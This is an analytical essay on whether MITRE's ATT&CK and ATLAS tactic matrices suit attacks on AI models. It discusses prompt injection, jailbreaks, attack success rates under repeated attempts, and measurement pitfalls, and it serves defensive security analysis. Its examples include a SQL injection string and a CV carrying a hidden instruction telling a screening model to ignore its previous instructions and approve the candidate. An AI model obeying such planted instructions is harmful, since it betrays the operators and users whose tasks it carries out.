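# Whether tactic matrices such as MITRE ATLAS fit attacks on probabilistic AI models

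## What a tactic matrix records about an attack

A tactic matrix is a table that sorts attackers' actions by purpose. Each column is an immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and the entries under it are ways of reaching that goal. The best-known example is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), a public catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains it. In 2021 MITRE launched ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a matrix with the same layout for attacks on AI systems. Some security companies now label alerts with ATLAS entries, as they already did with ATT&CK entries, but specialists disagree about whether the layout suits attacks on AI models. Much of the disagreement depends on what an entry does and does not record.

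### Four terms and one example

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE's own account of the design, describes an attack at four levels. A tactic is the adversary's immediate goal in taking an action, the "why". For example, if an intruder controls one office computer and wants passwords that will open others, the tactic is Credential Access. A technique is a general way of reaching the goal, the "how". In this example, the technique is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying credentials from where the operating system keeps them.

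Operating systems keep credentials in more than one place, and sub-techniques record which one an attacker targets. On Windows, an intruder can take credentials from the memory of LSASS, the process that checks logins, or from the Security Account Manager, a database of local accounts. On Linux, the targets are the files /etc/passwd and /etc/shadow. A procedure is a specific way somebody carried out a technique. In the paper's example, APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used the Windows scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape credentials from its memory.

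That single procedure takes up three entries: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. An analyst breaks an attack into actions and labels each one, so the matrix records individual actions rather than whole attacks, and a long intrusion is spread across many entries.

A table also slightly oversimplifies how tactics relate to techniques. In the first edition of the paper, Strom and colleagues called tactics the columns and techniques the cells, but they treat tactics as tags, and one technique can carry several. An intruder can schedule a task to survive a reboot (Persistence) or to run something with higher permissions (Privilege Escalation), so Scheduled Task/Job appears under both. Conversely, the same command can count as different techniques depending on the intruder's intent. Deleting files to hide traces belongs under Defense Evasion, while deleting them to destroy the victim's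 data belongs under Impact. An analyst has to infer the intent from the surrounding evidence.

Each technique also has a record, for which Strom and colleagues list nineteen fields in the 2020 revision. These include the platforms on which the technique works, the permissions it needs, the logs in which a defender might see it, advice on detection, mitigations, and examples of real use. One field, System Requirements, lists conditions the technique may depend on, such as the patch level. No field gives the technique's probability of success. This matters little for credential dumping, because reading the memory works given the right permissions and an unprotected process, and mostly doesn't otherwise, so a list of conditions comes close to describing when the attack succeeds.

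### Where ATT&CK came from

ATT&CK began as a scoring aid for an experiment. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), where its researchers could test ideas on a working part of the company's own network. They assumed that an intruder was already inside. One team imitated known hacking groups while another tried to detect that activity in sensor data from the machines. Both teams needed a common list of behaviours to record what the defenders had caught and missed. MITRE wrote the first ATT&CK model in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

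ATT&CK's columns originally covered what an intruder does after getting in. On a slide headed "ATT&CK: Deconstructing the Lifecycle", MITRE (2016) listed ten tactics, from Persistence to Command and Control, none of them about gaining entry. It also promised more detail on the phases after the exploit, the moment when an intruder first breaks into a machine. Such an intruder stays for weeks, moves between computers and leaves traces on each one, so a catalogue of post-entry behaviour gives the defender many chances to notice.

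MITRE has since changed the columns whenever they no longer covered attackers' goals. It separated Collection from Exfiltration because gathering data and moving it out of the network happen at different times and are visible in different places. In 2019 it added Impact because the existing tactics had been developed around information theft and did not cover ransomware or disk-wiping malware. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks in the October 2026 version, and the new material includes techniques that involve AI. Because MITRE can add columns, a missing one is only weak evidence that the layout doesn't fit attacks on AI models. But the existing columns record what one kind of adversary wanted, and Strom and colleagues expected that other domains might need different categories.

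Most entries in ATT&CK come from public reports of real incidents, and some come from research into attacks that intruders seem likely to adopt. The catalogue is not meant to be an exhaustive list of ways to attack software.

### The kill chain, and two statements about order

New readers often mistake ATT&CK for a kill chain, a model of an attack as a series of ordered phases. Researchers at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, published the best-known one in 2011, borrowing the idea from military targeting. Their Cyber Kill Chain has seven phases. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), builds malware suited to it (weaponization), and sends the malware, perhaps by email (delivery). The malware then triggers a flaw (exploitation) and sets up a lasting way in (installation). The intruder opens a channel to the malware (command and control) and finally steals, destroys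 or encrypts what they came for (actions on objectives). Each phase depends on the one before, so a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack.

ATT&CK describes attacks in more detail than the kill chain. Strom and colleagues argue that the kill chain is useful for seeing the broad course of an attack but does not show which individual actions an adversary takes or which logs and countermeasures correspond to them. MITRE's descriptions of ATT&CK suggest different things about whether tactics follow an order. In its answer about the kill chain, MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ) says that ATT&CK tactics "are unordered and may not all occur in a single intrusion", because an adversary's goals change along the way. But the design paper introduces ATT&CK as a model "reflecting the various phases of an adversary's attack lifecycle", and the FAQ's opening answer also refers to actions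 across a lifecycle.

The two claims can both be true if the phases are kinds of activity that recur in intrusions and that a given intruder can skip, repeat or reorder. Still, "phase" and "lifecycle" are words about time, and the published matrix runs from reconnaissance on the left to impact on the right, so readers have some reason to see a sequence in it.

### ATLAS

ATLAS copies ATT&CK's layout, terms and most of its columns. MITRE (2023) describes it as modelled on ATT&CK and complementary to it, with entries drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams, which attack systems to test them. Release 2026.07 of the data file on MITRE's site (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) contains 16 tactics, and 14 of them, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Impact, carry a reference to an ATT&CK counterpart. Some definitions barely mention AI. Credential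 Access is still about stealing account names and passwords, and the example under Execution is a PowerShell script. MITRE adapted others to AI, so Persistence can mean leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model, and Defense Evasion means evading security software that uses AI. ATLAS can also fall behind ATT&CK, which split its Defense Evasion column into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), while ATLAS 2026.07 keeps the old column.

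The other two columns have no ATT&CK counterpart. AI Model Access covers gaining access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to sending it queries through a public interface, or even physical access to the place where it collects its data. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model to practise on, poisoning the target model or crafting deceptive inputs. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, where a defender has little chance to interfere. Nearly all the growth since the launch has been in the techniques and sub-techniques within the columns. ATLAS started with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2021), and by September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a security vendor's page from August 2026 that credits MITRE for its figures,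 gives the current size as 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. The data file confirms the 16 tactics, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party extract of MITRE's May release, has the same 101 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now changes monthly and that a project with sixteen outside organisations added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Much of that work concerned language models and AI agents that act with little supervision.

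### Probabilistic models and the attacks on them

A conventional program follows written rules, so when it misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the line responsible. A machine-learned model has no such line, because its behavior comes from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until the model's outputs match the training examples well on average. Nobody specifies what the model should do with each input it might later receive. The model is probabilistic in the sense that its response to an attack is a matter of likelihood and isn't fixed by an explicit rule.

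One run of a trained model on an input is an inference. When the model is a classifier, such as a malware detector, an inference yields a score for each possible answer, say 0.97 for "malicious" and 0.03 for "harmless". A language model yields a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the chance of getting exactly that response is

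P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An attacker can usually succeed with any response in a set A, such as the replies that reveal a secret. The chance that one attempt with prompt x succeeds is the sum of P(y | x) over all responses y in A. This sum is seldom exactly 0 or 1, and attacking the model through its prompt means searching for an x that makes it large.

Random sampling accounts for only part of the uncertainty. An operator can set a language model to choose the most likely token every time, and a classifier normally gives the same file the same scores. Even then, there is no rule for predicting which inputs will defeat the model, and an attack that works on one prompt, image or model may fail on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which the attack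 works. Readers need to know which one a figure measures to interpret it.

Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly. Evasion means changing an input so that a model misjudges it, as when someone alters a malicious file until the detector scores it as harmless. MITRE cites a real-world case in which an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns, so the fault is in the parameters before anyone uses the model.

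Prompt injection means putting instructions in a language model's input that override what its operator or user intended. In ATLAS, MITRE's *Direct* defines the simplest form, in which the attacker types the instructions as a user of the model. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive through content that the system reads, such as a web page or a database record, and the victim may be an ordinary user who never sees them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse or its operator told it not to do. Jailbreaks and injection overlap, since MITRE counts it as direct injection when a user wants the model to produce harmful content.

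ATLAS leaves some room for likelihood. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting*, a copy of an ATLAS entry, describes an adversary who keeps revising a prompt until it works consistently, which implies that a prompt can work only some of the time. Techniques also carry a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. MITRE defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, with Feasible for those that have worked in a research or academic setting. The rating doesn't measure how well a technique works, so one that worked once in a thousand tries against a real company could be rated higher than one that worked every time in a laboratory.

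### Four meanings of "fit"

Whether a tactic matrix fits attacks on probabilistic AI models involves four questions, which can have different answers. For example, a table with a single column headed "Harm" would be useless, even though it would have a place for every attack and all analysts would use it the same way.

The least demanding test of the matrix is whether an analyst can place each attack somewhere in it. Broad columns and monthly additions make this test easy to pass. The matrix fails only if an attack's goal matches no tactic, as happened with destructive attacks in ATT&CK before 2019.

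A defender may learn little that matters from a correct label. Strom and colleagues give the example of intruders who run the Windows command ipconfig.exe to learn about a network, which is correctly classed under Discovery. Administrators run the same command all the time, so an alert on every use would produce too many false alarms, and they suggest that recording its use may be enough. With an attack on a model, a defender might want to know how often it works, what the model has permission to do, and what harm would follow, and a correct label may not help with any of these.

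The reasoning behind the split between Collection and Exfiltration gives a test of whether the columns match steps that attackers really take. Two columns should be separate when the actions under them have different purposes, can happen at different times, and give a defender different places to look. If one message to a chatbot counts as three tactics and a defender has only that message to inspect, the columns describe three aspects of a single step. A skipped column doesn't show a mismatch, since MITRE says that not every tactic need occur in an intrusion.

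Lastly, different analysts may classify the same attack differently. Analysts using ATT&CK already have to judge intent, as the file-deletion example shows, and prompt injection gives them more to judge. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes the technique as a way to gain a first foothold, bypass a model's defences or issue privileged commands. If an email with hidden instructions causes an office assistant program to forward a confidential file, one analyst might record Initial Access, another Exfiltration and a third both, and each could defend the choice from MITRE's definitions. A matrix can serve as a common language only to the extent that its users apply its terms in the same way. One can measure this by giving several analysts the same incident and comparing their labels.

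## Attacks that succeed only some of the time

One of the main arguments against using tactic matrices for AI models is that a matrix entry records that a technique exists or that somebody has used it, but not how often it works. A security team that labels an incident LLM Prompt Injection can't tell from the label alone whether the next attempt is likely to work. Defenders need to know the success rate most, because the risk from an attack on a model depends on how often it works when the attacker keeps trying.

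MITRE's ATLAS entry for prompt injection gives no success rate, and neither do the technique records in ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and an observation shows only that something happened at least once.

For many conventional attacks, a tester who succeeds once has learned most of what there is to know about the odds of succeeding again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. It classes the outcome of SQL injection as deterministic and that of prompt injection as non-deterministic. A website that runs the injected SQL command today will run it again tomorrow unless somebody changes the site. After one successful prompt injection, the tester still doesn't know whether the attack works nine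 times in ten or one time in a thousand.

### What repetition does to a small chance

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance. A defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to work therefore makes the attacker do about ten times as much work, which may matter little if the attempts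 are automated.

This calculation assumes that all targets are equally easy. A target here can be a system, a task the attacker wants carried out or a request the model should refuse. If half the targets have p = 2% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 1%. After 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has breached about 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or about 43% of all targets. If one target in a hundred has p = 100% and the others have p = 0, the average is again 1%, and the attacker has breached 1% of targets after 100 attempts on each.

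So if the reported rate is 1%, the same persistent attacker could breach 63%, 43% or 1% of targets. The share is highest when all targets are equally vulnerable, because a second success against the same target doesn't add to the number breached. The 43% is an average across targets that each face a risk of either 87% or zero, so someone who runs one of these systems would want to know which half it is in.

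In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method for predicting how many harmful requests will succeed with repeated attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Under this assumption, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero.

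Suppose an attack has succeeded on half the requests after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.4. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining share by 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, which leaves about 20% of the requests. If all requests were equally easy, as the equal-targets formula assumes, about 0.1% would remain. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that a fitted α applies only to the set of requests and the combination of attack, model and scoring method it was fitted on.

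They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text of a request did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained attacking model, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. A table of single-attempt success rates would therefore rank the two in the wrong order for an attacker who makes fifteen attempts.

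### Measured rates for prompt injection

Developers and public bodies have published enough figures to check these calculations against real models. In one of the earlier tests, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an AI agent handles email, files, travel and banking. The attacker hid instructions in material that the agent would read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, reports that a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average over five malicious tasks, and that the average rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had had a 57% chance on every try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than the average.

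Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, shows the same pattern at lower rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got past the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula with p = 4.7% gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but its 99% for 100 attempts is far too high because by then the attacker has used up most of the easy targets.

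The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026. For its coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks against the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. It repeated some tests with probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In rows marked "with thinking", the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. VentureBeat took comparable figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from that model's system card of February 2026.

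The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate, as if all targets were equally easy.

| Model and test | Added safeguards | Single attempts that worked | Tries per target | Targets breached at least once | Predicted if all targets were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo tasks (CAISI) | None described | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use with thinking (VentureBeat) | None | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99% |
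| Claude Opus 4.8, coding without thinking (Anthropic) | None | 17.44% | 200 | 38 of 40 (95%) | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding with thinking (Anthropic) | None | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding with thinking (Anthropic) | Probes | 0.18% | 200 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use with thinking (Anthropic) | None | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
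| Claude Opus 5, browser use with thinking (Anthropic) | None | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

In every row, the attacker breached fewer targets than the formula predicts, probably because the targets were unequal, though the attacker's tries may also have been too similar to count as independent. The two Opus 5 rows, at 0.56% for coding and 0.54% for computer use, come close to the invented example of equal averages. In coding, the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. In computer use, they all came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts worked, or about 7.5%. All 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. The overall success rates alone would suggest that the model is about equally safe in both settings.

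The success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on the probes for another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios breached rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. With so few successes this may be chance, but someone could still cite the first result to argue that the probes help, or the second to argue that they don't.

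An attack can still have a small chance of working even if every test attempt fails. In the browser test, Anthropic also ran Opus 5 with auto mode, which supplements the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 1,290 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 200 tries would have roughly a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The result is good against the attacker tested, but it doesn't establish that a more patient or inventive one would fail.

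Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, so the results call for some caution, but the tests favored the attacker in one respect. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

### When two published rates can be compared

Anthropic's system card also compares models from different companies, on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that grew out of a public competition run by Gray Swan. CAISI reports that more than 400 participants in that competition made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and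 the others through their public versions, which may have had some. This makes the comparison less even, although any such safeguards would have lowered the competitors' rates. Anthropic sets aside the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because contestants had used that model to find the attacks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that the test must measure what it is supposed to measure. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing two-year survival among patients who got it with three-year survival among patients who didn't.

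Published studies of jailbreaks have done something similar. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which Huang and colleagues compared two methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the lower rate got one response per harmful request. The other got 392, using varied sampling settings, and counted a success if the best of them was harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be, so most of the gap could come from the difference in counting.

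To see how much repetition alone can do, they sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88%, under a slightly different scoring system. An elaborate attack that only matches plain repetition hasn't been shown to add much, and few readers would have guessed from the published percentage that repetition alone could come so close.

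Measured success rates can be invalid even when studies count successes the same way. In most of these studies, a judge, often another language model, decides whether a response counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two equally safe models each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge scores 80% of responses correctly for both. If the judge tends to raise false alarms for one model and miss successes for the other, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%. The requests can also be flawed. Ten requests in the set of 160 were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the reviewers found that complying with only one of them would clearly break the rules.

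Researchers also disagree about what should count as success over several tries. *Best-of-N* studies count a request as breached if any attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it as breached only if every attempt works, to measure how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 80% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but succeeds on all ten only about 11% of the time. Counting any success suits an attacker who can retry freely, while requiring every attempt to work is closer to the concerns of one who has a single chance and wants to be sure of it.

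An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the model version, the setting, the safeguards, the number of tries, whether the rate is per attempt or per target, and who judged the result. Anthropic reports single-attempt rates of 0.2%, 0.56% and 3.70% for Opus 5 in different settings, but the attacks also differed, so these rates don't show that the model is safer in one setting than another.

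### The Technique Maturity filter

ATLAS gives techniques a maturity rating, which a hurried reader could mistake for a measure of likelihood. The levels rise from Feasible, for techniques that have worked in research, to Demonstrated, for those that have worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized, for those that an attacker has used in a real incident. MITRE added the rating to the ATLAS data file in September 2025. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced a Technique Maturity filter that shows or hides techniques in the matrix by level, which they say lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats".

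The maturity rating can't substitute for a probability of success, because estimating that probability requires the number of failed attempts, which incident reports rarely include. The rating also applies to a technique as a whole, while success depends on the model and its safeguards. PromptRiskDB's copy of the prompt injection entry lists its maturity as realized. The same rating applies to Claude Opus 4.8 browsing without safeguards, where Anthropic measured a 31.5% success rate per attempt, and to Claude Opus 5 browsing with auto mode, where it recorded no successful attacks.

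The rating can't go down either, because it is defined by whether attackers have used a technique. If developers made the technique ten times less effective next year, its rating would stay the same.

The filter is still useful for setting priorities, because risk also depends on whether anyone attempts an attack, and real incidents are decent evidence of that. A defender with limited time has good reason to look at Realized techniques before Feasible ones.

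### Phishing, password guessing and memory exploits

A more basic problem with the argument against the matrix is that many conventional attacks also work only some of the time, yet defenders find ATT&CK's entries for them useful.

Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get people to open a file or give up a password, is a clear case. If 3% of employees fall for a given email and it goes to 100 of them, the chance that at least one falls for it is about 95%, by the same formula. A single password guess is unlikely to work, but an attacker who tries many accounts is likely to get into at least one, because some people choose weak passwords. Some memory exploits also depend on chance. Operating systems place parts of a program at random positions in memory, so an exploit that has to guess among 256 positions fails on most tries. If the program restarts after every crash,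 the attacker can guess again.

In all three cases the risk depends on repetition, and targets differ from one another just as they do in Anthropic's tests. ATT&CK doesn't include success rates for any of these attacks. If a missing rate made a matrix unfit for prompt injection, it would also make ATT&CK unfit for phishing, which few security teams would accept. They get the rate elsewhere, for example by sending simulated phishing emails to their own staff, and use ATT&CK to learn how an attack would appear in the logs and which countermeasures apply. Those countermeasures often limit the number of tries without changing the chance that each one succeeds, as when an account locks after ten wrong passwords. A company can do the same with a chatbot by suspending users who keep sending suspicious prompts.

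A critic can reply that attack success rates for models are far less stable. CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports this. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks tailored to the same model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had held back.

Success rates also vary with a model's settings and version. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less often with thinking on (7.03% of attempts) than with it off (17.44%). In the browser test, the rate was higher with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). For Opus 5, the coding rate without thinking was 0.41%, about a fortieth of Opus 4.8's. Brodt and colleagues observe that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as companies update their models and filters.

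People's responses to phishing also vary with the wording of the email, the time of day and their last training session, which suggests that the difference is one of degree. Two features of models separate them from passwords but not from phishing. The first is that the same prompt can fail once and work the next time, because the model draws its words at random, whereas a wrong password fails every time. An employee who ignored a phishing email on Monday may likewise click on it on Friday. The second is that nobody can calculate a prompt's odds of success without testing it, whereas a defender can calculate the odds of a blind guess from the length of a random password or the number of possible memory positions. A company also has to test its staff to find out how often they click.

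The more serious difference is that many organisations run copies of the same model. An attacker can practise on a private account until something works, then use it on other people's systems. As Anthropic notes, a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. Limits on the number of tries don't help much, because the defender sees only one attempt and not the hundreds of rehearsals before it. A phisher can't rehearse on a copy of the victim, but conventional security has had a version of this problem for decades. Someone who steals a database of hashed passwords can test millions of guesses offline, then log in at the first attempt.

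The difference therefore looks like one of degree, though a large one, and its size is a reason to leave success rates out of the matrix. An ATLAS entry that gave a success rate for prompt injection would have to specify the model, the attack, the safeguards and the number of tries, and the rate could be wrong by a factor of forty when the next version came out. Researchers doubt that prompt injection can be fixed completely, so defenders will need success rates for some time, but each rate applies only to a particular system at a particular date.

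The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a success rate is what a defender "most needs". Someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to the company's bank account needs both a success rate and an estimate of the harm. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom, and CAISI warns against dismissing data theft just because that attack seldom worked. Neither the 57% average nor any ATLAS entry is enough to decide whether to grant access. An analyst who has just received an alert needs to know other things, such as what the attacker did and where to look for traces, and a percentage from a test would add little.

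A matrix can help teams run the right tests. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe has produced its first playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. They begin with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and users can choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to release the code publicly. A team could run such a playbook a few hundred times against its own chatbot, with its safeguards switched on, to measure how often the attack succeeds against the system it uses, and could repeat the test after each update.

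## Whether a weakness in a model can be patched

A new version of a model can make an attack about forty times less likely to succeed, as happened in Anthropic's coding test between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the attack will still work occasionally. Conventional software usually does better. The vendor corrects the faulty code, and the old attack fails every time against the updated version. Some critics of tactic matrices build an argument on this difference:

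1. A tactic matrix presupposes discrete flaws that somebody can patch.
2. Attacks on models exploit no such flaws.
3. So a tactic matrix doesn't fit attacks on models.

The claim about models is largely right for the best-known attacks, but the claim about matrices is wrong. A similar claim is true of the separate schemes that record vulnerabilities.

### SQL injection has a cure

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the case about models in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. (The agency withholds most of its staff's surnames.)

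Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The program takes whatever a visitor types and pastes it between the quotation marks of a database command:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '…'

A visitor who types `Smith` gets the record for Smith, but one who types `' OR '1'='1` gets every customer's record. The second input closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database carries out part of the visitor's data as an instruction.

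A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The command has a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database works out the command's structure from that. The database only compares the name with the names on file. No input can change the structure of the command, so programmers don't have to guess what attackers might type.

A developer has nowhere to put the placeholder in a language model's input. In David C's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements and then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one series of tokens and predicts what comes next. Both texts are part of x in P(y | x), the probability of response y given input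 x, and nothing in the calculation restricts instructions to the recruiter's text.

Developers try to add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards. David C lists three lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and marking for the model which part is data. He thinks such methods can make attacks harder, but they add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. A model learns from examples to treat marked text as data, so it only tends to do so, and the right wording may overcome that tendency. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper the post links to, found that attackers can get past most published defences by adapting to them.

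David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the system's billing file. A user who lacks that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the file. Engineers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions whenever it opens a file the user named. An office assistant built on a language model has no equally reliable way to tell whose request it is carrying out, because the user's words and a stranger's email arrive in the same input. David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language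 model.

He writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way they have SQL injection. His argument is about current language models and doesn't rule out a different architecture that keeps the two kinds of text apart.

The claim that attacks on models exploit no patchable flaw also does not hold for every attack in ATLAS. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes model files that run malicious code when a program loads them, and a developer can remove that risk by converting the file to a safe format. Data poisoning can leave a backdoor in a particular parameter file, which users can identify and replace with a clean copy. The claim does hold for prompt injection and, as a public warning from 2020 shows, for evasion.

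### Stolen passwords and other techniques without a flaw

In its design paper for ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) refers readers who want an exhaustive list of ways to attack software to two of its other catalogues. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists patterns of attack. MITRE links attack patterns against software to the weaknesses they exploit. ATT&CK records what adversaries do, whether or not a weakness in the software made it possible.

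In the technique Valid Accounts, an intruder obtains an employee's user name and password and logs in. The login page accepts the correct password, as its developers intended. The company can change the password or also require a code from the employee's phone, but the login software has no bug to fix. MITRE discusses Valid Accounts as a detection problem, because employees log in all day and a login alone seldom justifies an alert. A security team has much the same difficulty detecting an email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant, since the assistant is meant to read email.

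MITRE's worked examples of how it chooses entries also suggest that the matrix doesn't presuppose patchable flaws. Process injection means running code inside another program's live process. MITRE calls it difficult to mitigate because legitimate software does it too, and gave it its own entry under two tactics. SQL injection, which MITRE describes as exploiting a vulnerability that comes from poor code design, got no entry of its own. MITRE included it as a detail in Exploit Public-Facing Application because attackers carry it out and defenders counter it in much the same way each time. If the matrix were built around patchable flaws, one would expect SQL injection to fit it better than process injection does.

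Some ATT&CK techniques, such as Exploit Public-Facing Application, depend on vulnerable software. But an entry in the matrix doesn't stand for a particular flaw, so connecting techniques to flaws takes a separate procedure. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK® to Describe Vulnerabilities* offers three methods, which start from the type of vulnerability, the way the attacker exploits it, or the functionality that the attacker gains.

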